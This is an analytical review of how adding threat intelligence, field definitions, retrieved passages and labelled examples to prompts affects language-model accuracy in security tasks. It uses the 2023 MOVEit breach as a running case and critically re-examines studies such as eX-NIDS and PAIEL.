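# Adding threat intelligence and domain knowledge to prompts to reduce language model errors in cybersecurity

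## What language models get wrong in security work, and what can be added to the prompt

Prompt augmentation means adding outside knowledge to a language model's input when a question is asked, without retraining the model. In cybersecurity, much of that knowledge is threat intelligence, which is evidence about attackers and their tools, methods and infrastructure, in the form of database records or written reports. Human analysts already use outside knowledge in this way. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes how analysts in a security operations centre (the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks) check an alert against threat intelligence, vulnerability data and the importance of the machine involved. These teams want language models in large part because they get more alerts than they can read. But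 a model without the analyst's reference material has to rely on what it learned in training, and security facts are unusually hard to learn that way because many are long numbers that are nearly identical to others, and new ones appear every day.

### One vulnerability through five catalogues

In late May 2023 the CL0P gang, also known as TA505, began stealing data from MOVEit Transfer, a program that organisations use to send files, through a flaw that nobody else knew about. *#StopRansomware* (2023), a joint advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, is a typical threat report. It describes how the attackers inserted database commands into the MOVEit web application and installed LEMURLOOT, a web shell (a small hidden program that runs remote commands). They named the file human2.aspx so that it would pass for human.aspx, a legitimate part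 of MOVEit. The advisory also lists the attackers' IP addresses and the hashes, or digital fingerprints, of their files, which analysts call indicators of compromise.

The flaw is listed as CVE-2023-34362 in CVE, the public catalogue of individual software vulnerabilities. The identifier consists of the year, 2023, and a serial number. The flaw's record in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), *CVE-2023-34362*, consists mainly of a descriptive paragraph and a list of affected versions.

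A second catalogue, CWE, covers the types of mistake that cause such holes. *CVE-2023-34362* (2023), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, classifies this one as CWE-89, SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. *CWE-89*, from MITRE, the American non-profit behind several of these catalogues, gives an example in which a program should return only items that belong to the user. The program builds its query by pasting in whatever the user types as an item name. An attacker types `name' OR 'a'='a`. The first quotation mark ends the item name, so the database treats the rest as part of the command. Because 'a' always equals 'a', the attacker gets every item in the table.

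CAPEC, the catalogue of general attack patterns, describes SQL injection from the attacker's side. In MITRE's *CAPEC-66*, the attacker surveys the application for places that accept input, enters quotation marks and hyphens until a query breaks, works out the query's structure, and then writes one that reads or changes the data. AKAOMA's *CAPEC-66 SQL Injection*, a mirror of MITRE's data, shows the pattern's link to CWE-89.

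ATT&CK, also from MITRE, is based on the behaviour of real attackers. It describes their aims, called tactics, and the ways they achieve them, called techniques. For example, CISA classified the MOVEit break-in under the tactic Initial Access and the technique Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190).

Finally, CVSS is a formula that turns a vulnerability's properties into a severity score from 0 to 10. *CVE-2023-34362* (2023), a record from the security company Tenable, lists a score of 9.8 and the ratings behind it, in a compressed form that begins AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N. This means that an attacker can reach the flaw over the network, the attack is not complex, and it needs neither an account nor any action by a user. The ratings for damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability are all high. The 9.8 comes from version 3.1 of the formula, and the same flaw scores 10 under the older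 version 2, so it has at least two correct CVSS scores.

Some links between the catalogues are weaker than others. MITRE publishes the link from CWE-89 to CAPEC-66, but its page for CAPEC-66 lists no ATT&CK technique, and CISA's analysts chose T1190 using their own judgement. A separate project from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense maps exploited vulnerabilities directly to ATT&CK. Its *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities SQL Injection Capability Group* lists T1059 (running commands) as the primary impact of an SQL injection flaw in Accellion's file-transfer product, an earlier target of the same gang, and T1005 (taking data from the local system) as a secondary impact. One SQL injection can therefore have several technique numbers, depending on whether the analyst is classifying how the attacker got in or what the attacker could do next.

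### Four kinds of error

The training data of a model with an April 2023 cutoff doesn't cover CVE-2023-34362, and with nothing added to the prompt, the best the model can do is say so. This kind of gap is growing fast. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November. Another counter, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Google's researchers saw monthly disclosures rise from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. At 10,000 a month, a model with six-month-old training data lacks information about some 60,000 vulnerabilities.

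Outdated knowledge is a problem similar to missing knowledge, but it is harder to notice. CISA put three of CL0P's techniques under the tactic Defense Evasion, which was correct in version 13 of ATT&CK. In April 2026, MITRE split that tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026). A model trained before the split will still answer "Defense Evasion" with no sign of doubt. MITRE's *Version History* suggests that new versions appear about every six months. Version 20 has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in its main part alone (MITRE, *Updates*, October 2026).

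Models also confuse identifiers. MOVEit Transfer has had another SQL injection flaw, CVE-2023-36934, and its description in NVD's *CVE-2023-36934* is nearly the same as that of the first. According to the NVD descriptions, version 2023.0.1 fixes the first flaw, but the second requires 2023.0.4. If a model swaps the two numbers, an administrator running 2023.0.1 could wrongly conclude that the server is safe from the second flaw. People also make mistakes with identifiers. A reprint of the announcement by CISA (2023) drops the last digit of the first flaw's number, giving CVE-2023-3436, and the original advisory has "1505.003" in one place where the technique number should be T1505.003.

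The third kind of error is misreading a field or unit. A flow record summarizes a network connection in one line, listing addresses, ports, byte counts, duration and flags. Suppose one shows 1,200,000 bytes leaving the MOVEit server and a duration of 3,000. If the unit is milliseconds, the server sent 400,000 bytes a second, which could be a theft in progress. A model that takes the unit for seconds gets 400 bytes a second and may dismiss the connection as background traffic.

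Models also invent details, which researchers call hallucination. A model asked for the hash of the LEMURLOOT web shell may produce sixty-four characters in the correct format that match no file. Adding an invented hash to a blocklist has no effect, but adding an invented IP address could block a legitimate user.

Added knowledge can clearly fix the first kind of error, provided that someone has written the knowledge down and the search finds it. It should also help with identifiers, since copying a number is easier than recalling one, though the model could easily mix up the two MOVEit records if both are in the same prompt. If the unit error came from missing information, one line stating that durations are in milliseconds will correct it. Added knowledge may not stop the model from inventing details. A real hash in the prompt removes the need to guess one, but the model can still make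 up what the prompt leaves out.

Some other mistakes remain however much reference material is added, because the model already has the information it needs. CVE-2023-36934 affects MOVEit Transfer before version 2020.1.11, but a model that reads version numbers as decimals will take 2020.1.6 for the newer release and call it safe. CISA warns that a victim who rebuilds the web server but keeps the old database also keeps the gang's user accounts stored in it. If that warning is in the prompt and the model still calls the rebuilt system clean, it has reasoned badly, and a second report would not help. The distinction between missing knowledge and bad reasoning is not perfectly sharp, since a note on how version numbers work is also added knowledge and might fix the first mistake. A mistake can fairly be counted as bad reasoning if a competent person with the same prompt would have avoided it.

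### What to add, and how it gets there

The easiest additions are definitions and standards, such as the meaning and unit of each log field, the protocol numbers for TCP (6) and UDP (17), and the text of CWE-89. They are short and seldom change, so an engineer can write them once and attach them to every question of the same type.

Look-ups add facts about the specific case. A program takes the IP address or CVE number from the alert, queries a database with it and pastes the result into the prompt, such as the address's reputation or the vulnerability's record. Researchers have tried combining definitions and look-ups on network alerts. A look-up returns only what someone has entered, and some vulnerability records now get less detail. NIST, the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database, used to aim to analyse every CVE and add details such as severity scores, but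 now chooses which ones to analyse based on risk. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that NIST puts records from before March 2026 that it had not yet analysed into a category called "Not Scheduled", unless the flaw is on the government's list of those known to be under attack. NIST also no longer routinely adds its own score where the submitter has supplied one.

Adding earlier alerts and their analyst verdicts to the prompt can show a model what is normal on a particular network, which no public catalogue contains. Solved examples can also show the form an answer should take.

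Users can also paste a whole report into the prompt. CISA's MOVEit advisory (2023) is a 22-page PDF, which a current model can easily process. But much of it covers an earlier campaign against a product called GoAnywhere and malware that the gang used elsewhere. Its table of 18 ATT&CK techniques covers the gang's whole toolkit, so a careless reader would attribute many more techniques to the MOVEit attack than the evidence supports.

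The alternative is to add only the relevant passages and let a search step pick them from a larger collection. This is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In its basic form it goes like this:

1. Before any question arrives, a program cuts the collection into passages and computes an embedding for each one, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
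2. An analyst asks, say, which web shell the attackers left on the MOVEit server. The program computes an embedding for the question too.
3. It compares the numbers and takes the closest few passages. Many systems match exact words as well, which matters when a question turns on a CVE number.
4. It assembles the prompt from instructions, the passages with their sources, and the question.
5. The model writes an answer, ideally with a pointer to the passage behind each claim.

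The model receives only the passages that the search returns. If step 3 returns CISA's passage on DEWMODE, the web shell that the same gang used against Accellion, a model that follows that passage will give the wrong name. The collection also needs updating. CISA reissued the advisory on 16 June 2023 to remove old addresses from the GoAnywhere campaign and add new ones, so a system that still held the first edition would keep supplying the withdrawn addresses.

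The main alternative to adding information to the prompt is fine-tuning, which changes an existing model's internal parameters by training it further on security texts or solved tasks. *When LLMs Meet Cybersecurity* (Zhang, Bu and colleagues, 2024) calls fine-tuning the general practice for building a security model, since training one from scratch is so hard. *Large Language Models for Cyber Security* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the promising ways of adapting models to the field. A year later, Habibzadeh and colleagues named prompt engineering, the design of the input, as the most widely used way of adapting models. Fine-tuning suits knowledge that rarely changes, such as the vocabulary of a field or the format of a report. It works poorly for facts when ten thousand new ones arrive each month, because each update requires more training and the finished model contains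 no record of the sources behind its answers. With augmentation, someone updates the database and the next answer can use the new information, but every question needs a longer prompt and the answer depends on the search. The two methods work well enough together, since a fine-tuned model can still read retrieved passages.

### Scoring the answers

Grounding is the degree to which the supplied material supports each claim in an answer, which is different from whether the claim is true. In the National Vulnerability Database's record for CVE-2023-34362, the description says versions before 2023.0.1 are affected, while the machine-readable list includes everything before 2023.0.2. A model could therefore cite the same record to call version 2023.0.1 either safe or vulnerable. An answer given without any supplied material can also be correct, even though it has no grounding.

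When the right answer is a list, researchers usually count with precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's answers that are right, and recall is the share of the right answers that the model found. Say the task is to extract the ATT&CK techniques from CISA's advisory, with its table of 18 as the answer key, and the model names 15, of which 12 are in the table. Precision is 12/15, or 80%. Recall is 12/18, or about 67%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

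F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.80 × 0.67 / (0.80 + 0.67) ≈ 0.73

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two, so a model can't score well by giving only a few safe answers. A model that names only four techniques, all of them correct, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 22%. The ordinary average of the two is 0.61, but F1 is 0.36. The score also depends on what the grader accepts as a match. If a model answers T1505 where the table has its sub-technique T1505.003, a strict grader marks the answer wrong and a lenient one marks it right.

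## Explaining network alerts with definitions and looked-up facts

A flow record is almost all numbers, and nobody can read one without knowing what its fields mean, so network alerts are a natural place to test whether definitions and looked-up facts help a language model. In the most direct test, Houssel, Layeghy and colleagues at the University of Queensland (*eX-NIDS*, 2025) gave GPT-4 and Llama 3 flow records that a detector had flagged as malicious and asked for explanations, with and without added material.

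NIDS stands for network intrusion detection system, software that watches traffic and raises alerts. Many of these systems use machine learning and output a label without a reason. SHAP, a common remedy, scores each field by how much it pushed the detector towards its decision. But an analyst who learns that the field TCP_WIN_MAX_IN mattered most still has to work out why that would be suspicious. A language model can explain why in plain English if it has the relevant information.

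*Towards Explainable Network Intrusion Detection using Large Language Models* (Houssel, 2024), by the group behind eX-NIDS, found GPT-4 and Llama 3 unfit to detect malicious flows but promising as explainers. It also reported that they were nearly 7,000 times slower than lightweight detectors. eX-NIDS therefore uses an ordinary detector to make the decision and a language model only to explain it.

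### How eX-NIDS builds the prompt

1. The detector labels a flow record as malicious.
2. A program pastes the record into a template, which tells the model that the detection system has flagged this traffic and asks it to explain why, citing specific values. This alone is the basic prompt, which serves as the baseline.
3. A module called the Prompt Augmenter adds the name and definition of each field, including its unit.
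4. It looks up the record's protocol numbers and adds the names.
5. It looks up the source and destination IP addresses, and adds their location, any threat intelligence about them, and earlier connections from an internal database.
6. The model writes its explanation.

The additions address errors that Houssel and colleagues saw with the basic prompt. The models sometimes cited values that weren't in the record, such as an IP address. They also misunderstood fields and treated ordinary details as suspicious. For example, Llama 3 called source port 54611 unusual and suggested that an attacker might be using it to get past a firewall, but a client's operating system picks a high port number like this for almost every connection it opens.

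Houssel's 2024 paper recommended RAG, but eX-NIDS doesn't use it. Houssel and colleagues argue that flow records are structured data, so a traditional database can find what is needed without embeddings. This seems right, since searching for passages with a similar meaning wouldn't help identify protocol 17 as UDP. A similarity search could also confuse IP addresses such as 18.219.193.20 and 18.219.193.21, which are nearly identical as text but may belong to different people. The drawback is that a look-up needs a key, so eX-NIDS can't find a threat report that describes the same behaviour from a different address.

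### The test

Houssel and colleagues took 50 malicious flows from the public dataset NF-CSE-CIC-IDS2018-v2. The traffic comes from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *IDS 2018*, for which researchers staged attacks from 50 machines on an organisation with 420 machines and 30 servers. Sarhan, Layeghy and Portmann later used the program nProbe to convert the recorded packets into flow records with 43 fields each. They describe the conversion in *Towards a Standard Feature Set for Network Intrusion Detection System Datasets* (2021).

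The models were Llama 3 70B and a preview version of GPT-4 from November 2023. Two experts read every explanation and judged it on three measures:

- **Explanation correctness.** The arguments have to make sense as interpretations of the traffic. A single bad argument fails the whole explanation.
- **Feature consistency.** The model has to use the fields' values and definitions properly. Giving throughput in bytes per second when the field is in bits per second is a failure.
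- **Factual consistency.** The explanation must not contain invented or miscalculated details, such as a wrong conversion from milliseconds to minutes.

The table gives the share of explanations that passed.

| Model | Prompt | Correctness | Feature consistency | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Basic | 26% | 84% | 42% |
| Llama 3 70B | Augmented | 36% | 100% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | Basic | 40% | 96% | 78% |
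| GPT-4 | Augmented | 80% | 100% | 92% |

(The text of the paper puts Llama 3's gain in factual consistency at 38 percentage points, but the figures in its table are 48 points apart.)

With the augmented prompt, both models used the fields consistently every time and made far fewer factual mistakes, but their explanations differed in correctness. Llama 3 used every field properly and got its facts right 90% of the time, yet 64% of its explanations still contained at least one bad argument. Houssel and colleagues report that Llama 3 failed to use the five earlier connections in the prompt, which GPT-4 did use. It also still made mistakes converting milliseconds to seconds, a calculation the model has to do itself even when a definition supplies the unit.

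The sample is small, so some of these gains may be due to chance. Llama 3's correctness rose 10 points, from 13 correct explanations to 18. This could easily be chance, because the standard error of the difference is about 9 points if the two sets of explanations are treated as independent samples. GPT-4's increase from 20 correct explanations to 40 is unlikely to be chance. Its gain in factual consistency, from 39 to 46, is borderline.

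The all-or-nothing rule also makes the correctness scores understate how many individual arguments are right. Both GPT-4 explanations printed in the paper make eight arguments. If every explanation made eight, and each argument were right or wrong independently, a score of 40% would mean that about 89% of the arguments were right, and 80% would mean about 97%. An analyst who reads many explanations will still come across some that contain errors.

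The extra material made the average prompt five times as long, from 461 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to 2,308, and lengthened the answers from 460 tokens to 562. Houssel and colleagues estimate that 1,000 explanations cost $5.75 with the basic prompt and $10.37 with the augmented one, at $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The second figure is slightly too low because it is based on 460-token answers. The longer answers bring it to $11.39, so augmentation roughly doubles the cost, to a little over one cent per alert. On the group's own machine, the time Llama 3 took per explanation rose from 4 seconds to 6.

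### A 71-minute connection that lasted 47 milliseconds

Houssel and colleagues print one flow record with GPT-4's explanation of it under each prompt. The augmented explanation, which they present as a clear improvement, is better in some ways but also contains serious mistakes that can be caught using the record. The calculations below are not in the paper but use only numbers printed there.

In the record, 18.219.193.20 connects to port 80, the standard web port, on 172.31.69.25. The client sends 1,247 bytes in 11 packets and the server returns 2,406 bytes in 10. TCP_FLAGS is 27, FLOW_DURATION_MILLISECONDS is 4,294,920, and DURATION_IN and DURATION_OUT are both 47.

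Each TCP packet carries a set of on-off flags, and each flag has a number. SYN (2) opens a connection, ACK (16) acknowledges what the other side sent, PSH (8) asks for prompt delivery of data, and FIN (1) closes the connection. The record's flag value of 27 can only be 16 + 8 + 2 + 1, so the record contains all four.

The TCP flags field covers the whole flow, so it can include both SYN and FIN even though it would be odd for one packet to carry both. *RFC 9565* (Boucadair), the internet standard for this field, specifies that a flag's bit is 1 if any packet in the flow had that flag. *RFC 7125* (Trammell and Aitken, 2014) gave the same rule ten years earlier. A TCP connection that opens, transfers some data and closes in the usual way will therefore often have a value of 27. That value isn't evidence of a malformed packet, though it doesn't rule one out.

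With the basic prompt, GPT-4 wrote that SYN and FIN don't usually appear in the same packet, and suggested either an attempt to bypass a firewall or a SYN flood, an attack that overwhelms a server with connection requests. A definition should fix this kind of error. Sarhan's *Dataset Card for NF-CSE-CIC-IDS2018-v2* defines the field as "Cumulative of all TCP flags". With definitions in the prompt, GPT-4 did write about flags in the same flow instead of the same packet, and noted that they normally belong to separate stages of a connection. But it still called their presence together unusual and suggested scanning, even though it had the information it needed to see that the flags were normal.

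The duration is worse. Converted to minutes, 4,294,920 milliseconds is about 71.6, and with the augmented prompt GPT-4 did this conversion correctly. It said that more than 71 minutes was atypical for web traffic and could be a persistent connection for keeping unauthorised access. But other fields in the record show a connection of 47 milliseconds. Throughput is the number of bits sent divided by the time taken, so each candidate duration predicts a different value:

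| Direction | Throughput in the record | Expected for 47 ms | Expected for 71.6 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client to server | 200,000 bits/s | about 212,000 bits/s | 2.3 bits/s |
| Server to client | 400,000 bits/s | about 410,000 bits/s | 4.5 bits/s |

A duration of 47 milliseconds fits, allowing for rounding, but 71 minutes is about 90,000 times too long. GPT-4's augmented explanation is inconsistent about the duration. One point is that the high throughput means a lot of data moved "in a short period", and the next is that the connection lasted over 71 minutes.

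The strange number almost certainly comes from a counter error. A 32-bit counter can hold 2^32 values, from 0 to 4,294,967,295, and it wraps around to the top of this range if a calculation takes it below zero. If a program measures time in microseconds and mistakenly subtracts the end time from the start time, a connection of 47 milliseconds gives −47,000. The counter instead holds 4,294,967,296 − 47,000 = 4,294,920,296, and dividing by 1,000 gives 4,294,920 milliseconds, which matches the record to the last digit. The exact bug may be different, but the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

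nProbe's default settings are also evidence against a 71-minute connection. *Temporal Analysis of NetFlow Datasets for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Luay, Layeghy and colleagues, 2025) reports that nProbe exports flow data at intervals of at most two minutes by default. Longer connections get split into several records. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) explains that the first record may then lack the end of the connection and the next may lack its opening. A real 71-minute connection would normally have its SYN in the first record and its FIN in the last. Here both are in the same record, so the flags that GPT-4 found suspicious are another sign that the connection was short.

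### Definitions and valid data

Defining a field for a model does not ensure that the field's value is correct. GPT-4 correctly applied an accurate definition of FLOW_DURATION_MILLISECONDS, but the value was wrong. The definition arguably made the result more misleading. GPT-4 only called the duration "quite high" with the basic prompt, but with the augmented prompt it gave a precise and alarming 71 minutes, which an analyst is more likely to remember and act on.

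The three measures can't reliably catch this kind of error. Houssel and colleagues illustrate factual consistency with a model that converts 4,294,964 milliseconds to 43 minutes "instead of the actual 71 minutes". But 4,294,964 is what the same counter error would produce for a connection of 3 milliseconds. A model that answers 71 minutes passes the test because its claim agrees with the record, even though the claim is false. The paper doesn't say how the experts judged the printed explanation, but what it says about the flags should be enough to fail it under the strict rule for correctness. If the experts passed it and others like it, the 80% figure is too high.

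Bad values also appear in other datasets and on working networks. *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) reports many negative durations in versions of CICIDS-2017, an older intrusion dataset. Those are easier to spot than a value that has wrapped round to 71 minutes, which looks plausible. *Flow length and size distributions in campus Internet traffic* (2018) reports that hardware exporters sometimes produce corrupted records with implausible durations, which the researchers had to filter out. They published no time-related results because they didn't trust the timing.

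Definitions can also be wrong. Sarhan's dataset card defines both DURATION_IN and DURATION_OUT as the duration of the client-to-server stream, which can't be right for both. Luay and colleagues repeat the error in their newer version of the dataset. It doesn't matter in the sample record, where both values are 47, but when the values differ, a model relying on the definitions would confuse the two directions.

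The obvious remedy is to check the data before it reaches the model. A few lines of code could compare the duration with the throughput, or flag any nProbe record whose duration exceeds the export limit, and then remove the value or mark it as unreliable. Adding a note to the prompt that durations near 4,294,967 milliseconds are errors might also work. eX-NIDS doesn't include this kind of information about how the measuring tool fails. Current models are far better at reasoning than GPT-4 was in 2023 and may well detect the contradiction without help, but no one seems to have published a rerun of the experiment with them.

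The looked-up facts are more useful than the definitions in this example, though they also need careful interpretation. The augmented explanation includes two facts that an analyst would want and couldn't work out from the record. The source address was known for SSH brute-force activity (repeated attempts to guess remote-login passwords), and it had connected to the same server before. But this flow went to the web port, so a reputation for guessing SSH passwords doesn't explain it. The traffic also dates from 2018, years before the experiment, and IP addresses change hands, so the reputation may have come from someone else's activity.

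*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) describes an agent that builds a timeline of an incident and then adds reputation data for the machines, users and addresses involved. The agent uses reputation to strengthen or weaken an interpretation, but never as a verdict by itself. It then looks for evidence both for and against an attack.

### The limits of the experiment

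Houssel and colleagues added definitions, protocol names and facts about IP addresses together. They did not run an ablation, in which researchers remove one component at a time to see how much each contributes, so we can't tell which additions produced GPT-4's 40-point gain in correctness. The definitions probably account for the perfect feature consistency, since that measure is largely about definitions and units. But they may also account for most of the 1,847 extra tokens, and a much shorter prompt might have worked as well. Redundant text adds cost and can also make answers worse.

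The most serious gap in the test is that it included only malicious flows, which Houssel and colleagues justify as the most relevant for industrial use. Detectors raise false alarms, and an analyst needs to know which alerts to ignore. In the eX-NIDS prompt, the model is told that the traffic has been flagged as malicious and asked why, which leaves it little room to reply that the traffic looks normal. In the sample explanation, GPT-4 interpreted a 2,406-byte web response as possible data theft, a mix of large and small packets as possible scanning, and packets that all took a similar route as typical of direct attacks. It would probably have said much the same about a harmless visit to a website. A test with false alarms would show whether the added facts ever lead the model to disagree with the detector.

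The prompt in *Advancing Autonomous Incident Response* (2025) combines an alert with retrieved threat reports and results from VirusTotal, a service that pools many security companies' verdicts on files and addresses. It also instructs the model to give no answer if the context doesn't support one. A similar instruction would be easy to add to eX-NIDS, though it would need testing on harmless traffic too.

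The explanations may also not reflect what the detector relied on. The model is given the flow record and the detector's verdict but nothing about how the detector reached it, so it can only suggest why someone might find the traffic suspicious. Newer models have the same problem. Freitas, Rodrigues and colleagues compared explanations by GPT-5 and a smaller open model, GPT-OSS-20B, with SHAP scores for detectors trained on three intrusion datasets. On their own, the language models invented feature importance. A better model can't fix this because the information isn't in the prompt, but adding the SHAP scores would at least supply it.

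Finally, no working analysts took part. An earlier study by Ziems and colleagues (2023), which Houssel and colleagues discuss, found that people who read a language model's explanations of a detector scored 39.5% higher on a quiz than people who read rule-based explanations. But that study measured understanding and didn't rigorously check whether the explanations were correct. Wrong explanations could do more harm if people find them clear and persuasive.

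### A successor with an ablation and analysts

*PAIEL*, the closest successor to eX-NIDS, fills two of these gaps. Kaneko, Okada and colleagues at Panasonic presented it at a workshop in February 2026. It explains single packets instead of flow records and focuses on industrial protocols, mainly BACnet, which controls equipment in buildings. To add material to the prompt, PAIEL looks up the packet's service code in a database built from the protocol's specification, much as eX-NIDS looks up field definitions. It also uses RAG to find related passages in the specification documents.

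In one of their examples, a packet contains the line "Record Data: 12". Without added material, the model misread 12 as the length of the data in bytes. When given the specification's entry for that type of message, it correctly identified 12 as the data that a device was to write to a file.

Kaneko and colleagues tested the look-up and the RAG passages separately and together, using Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model. One author rated the model's explanations of 19 real BACnet captures for accuracy from 1 to 5. The average was 4.86 with nothing added, 4.89 with the look-up, 4.60 with RAG alone and 4.89 with both. The look-up made almost no difference to accuracy, and RAG alone seems to have lowered it. For relevance to an analyst, the scores were 3.18 with nothing added, 3.23 with the look-up, 3.26 with RAG alone and 3.63 with both. Condensing the retrieved text as well raised relevance to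 3.82, while accuracy fell to 4.84.

These results are hard to compare with GPT-4's jump from 40% to 80%, although they look much less impressive. A score of 4.86 out of 5 leaves almost no room for improvement, while under the eX-NIDS rule, one bad argument is enough to fail an explanation. The packets in PAIEL's published examples also contain readable names, such as "atomicWriteFile (7)", so the basic prompt already includes some of what eX-NIDS had to add. With only 19 captures and one rater, who knew the project, a difference of a few hundredths is not meaningful. The study still suggests that exact look-ups are the safer addition and that passages found by similarity are more useful when combined with them.

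Kaneko and colleagues also gave PAIEL to seven analysts, who compared its explanations with the plain model's on their own packet files. The analysts wanted to use PAIEL much more (4.29 against 2.57 out of 5) and thought it would save them more time (4.43 against 3.86), although nobody timed them. They also rated it higher for accuracy and reliability (3.83 against 3.50), but found its longer explanations somewhat harder to read. Protocol knowledge helped them understand what a packet was doing, but it didn't help them tell normal traffic from abnormal, for which they rated PAIEL 3.29 and the plain model 3.43.

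## Examples, field values and earlier events in log analysis

Definitions tell a model what a log field means, but not what is normal on a particular network or which of several reasonable labels an organisation wants for an event. Other additions to the prompt can supply that. Take this line from a Linux server's login records:

`Invalid user admin from 167.114.13.150 port 57198`

With nothing added to the prompt, a good model can explain that someone tried to log in remotely with a username that doesn't exist on the server. The table shows what else it could conclude with different additions. Everything in the table is invented except the code TT:AC-CR, which comes from an Italian reporting scheme.

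| Addition | Text in the prompt | What the model can now conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled example | A similar line from last month, with the verdict "password guessing" | This is probably password guessing too |
| Typical field values | Users on this server are deploy and backup, and they log in from the office network | Both the name and the address are unusual here |
| Classification scheme | TT:AC-CR means login attempts with different users | The report may need the code TT:AC-CR |
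| Earlier events | In the past ten minutes this address tried 60 usernames, then logged in as deploy | The attacker got in |

### Labelled examples

Fetterman, in *Defending at Machine Speed*, tested labelled examples at the log-analysis company Splunk. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024, had to decide whether scripts in PowerShell, a Windows scripting language, were malicious. The prompt contained no examples, the same six examples every time, or the most similar examples from a database. The test used 1,000 scripts, half of them malicious, so the published rates convert to roughly these counts:

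| Examples in the prompt | False alarms | Malicious scripts missed | Accuracy | Seconds per script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 141 | 0 | 86% | 0.74 |
| Same six | 81 | 5 | 92% | 0.74 |
| Two most similar | 14 | 55 | 93% | 2.5 |
| Four most similar | 19 | 55 | 93% | 6.3 |

Retrieving similar examples instead of using the fixed six raised accuracy by only one percentage point, but it changed the type of error. False alarms fell from 81 to 14, which might appeal to a team with too many alerts, but 50 more malicious scripts got through. Fetterman also fine-tuned RoBERTa, a much smaller model, which classified scripts in microseconds with 99% accuracy. For a narrow yes-or-no question with plenty of labelled data, prompting a general model may be the wrong approach.

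Examples helped GPT-4 even more in an earlier test on network traffic. In *Large Language Models in Wireless Application Design*, Zhang, Bin Sediq and colleagues (2024) report that GPT-4, when given ten labelled connections, detected DDoS attacks, which flood a target with traffic, with over 95% accuracy. They call this a 90% improvement, presumably meaning a relative gain from about 50%, which is no better than chance. The older GPT-3.5 sometimes got worse as they added examples.

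Both experiments may suffer from leakage, where the prompt contains a near-copy of the test item. Zhang and colleagues took the examples and the test items from the same dataset. A DDoS tool can send thousands of nearly identical connections, so a model could score well by matching a test item to its near-copy. Malicious scripts also come in families that share most of their code, and a search for the most similar example will find a near-copy if there is one. Neither study describes removing these near-copies. Leakage can't fully explain the results on Fetterman's scripts, since retrieval made the model miss more of the malicious ones.

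A stricter test would keep whole attack families out of the examples, or take the examples from before a certain date and the test items from after it. Near-copies of test items can be realistic, though, because attackers reuse their tools and a security team's own archive will contain earlier versions of many attacks. A score that depends on near-copies is a fair estimate of performance on repeat attacks but is probably much too high for new ones.

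### Instructions tuned on the test

Leakage can also come from the instructions. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested models on operating-system logs from 51 scenarios, some of them harmless. The tasks included finding persistence (changes that let an attacker keep access) and exfiltration (theft of data). The first prompt defined the task briefly. The second added detail from ATT&CK, examples of the behaviour, and things to ignore, such as temporary files. It also required evidence on both sides and a rating of low, medium or high suspicion, and only "high" counted as a detection.

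F1 rose for all four models that they tested with both prompts, on both tasks. Anand and colleagues credit most of the gain to the added detail. But the rating scale would reduce false alarms by itself, and they also report how F1 changes if "medium" counts as a detection. Combining the two sets of figures gives the columns on the right:

| Model | Persistence: first prompt | Second prompt | Second, "medium" counted | Exfiltration: first prompt | Second prompt | Second, "medium" counted |
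|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.17 |

Most of the gain disappears, except for Gemini 2.5 Flash on exfiltration. This comparison isn't exact, because a model that can rate an event "medium" may list doubtful events it would otherwise leave out. Still, the added knowledge probably contributed less than it is credited with. The researchers also refined the second prompt by studying false alarms from two scenarios per task, and kept those scenarios in the test.

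### A classification scheme supplied as a file

Italian organisations that report a serious incident to the national response team must describe it using a scheme of 22 fields with 144 possible values. Zambelli, Othman and Russo tested whether GPT-5.1 could fill in 17 of these fields for 52 attack logs in *TC–ACN-Based Cyber Incident Reporting Using Large Language Models*, presented in February 2026. One of the three researchers filled in the same fields by hand. They scored the model by Hamming accuracy, the share of all fields in which its value matched the researcher's.

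The paid version of ChatGPT ran with and without the official file that defines the scheme. The free version couldn't accept the file. Each setup ran once with a fresh session for every log and once with all the logs in a single session.

| Version | Scheme file | Fresh sessions | Single session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid | Yes | 0.579 | 0.562 |
| Paid | No | 0.331 | 0.251 |
| Free | No | 0.536 | 0.558 |

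The file seems to have raised the paid version's accuracy by 25 percentage points with fresh sessions and 31 with a single one. But the free version without the file was almost as accurate as the paid version with it. Zambelli and colleagues don't explain this, so it is hard to know how much the file helps.

Fresh sessions made less difference. They raised the paid version's score by about 2 points with the file and 8 without it, and lowered the free version's by 2. In a single session, the earlier logs and the model's own answers stay in the prompt, so one wrong code can influence the next. That might explain why the paid version gained more from fresh sessions when it didn't have the file, which could have helped correct such errors, but the free version doesn't fit the pattern.

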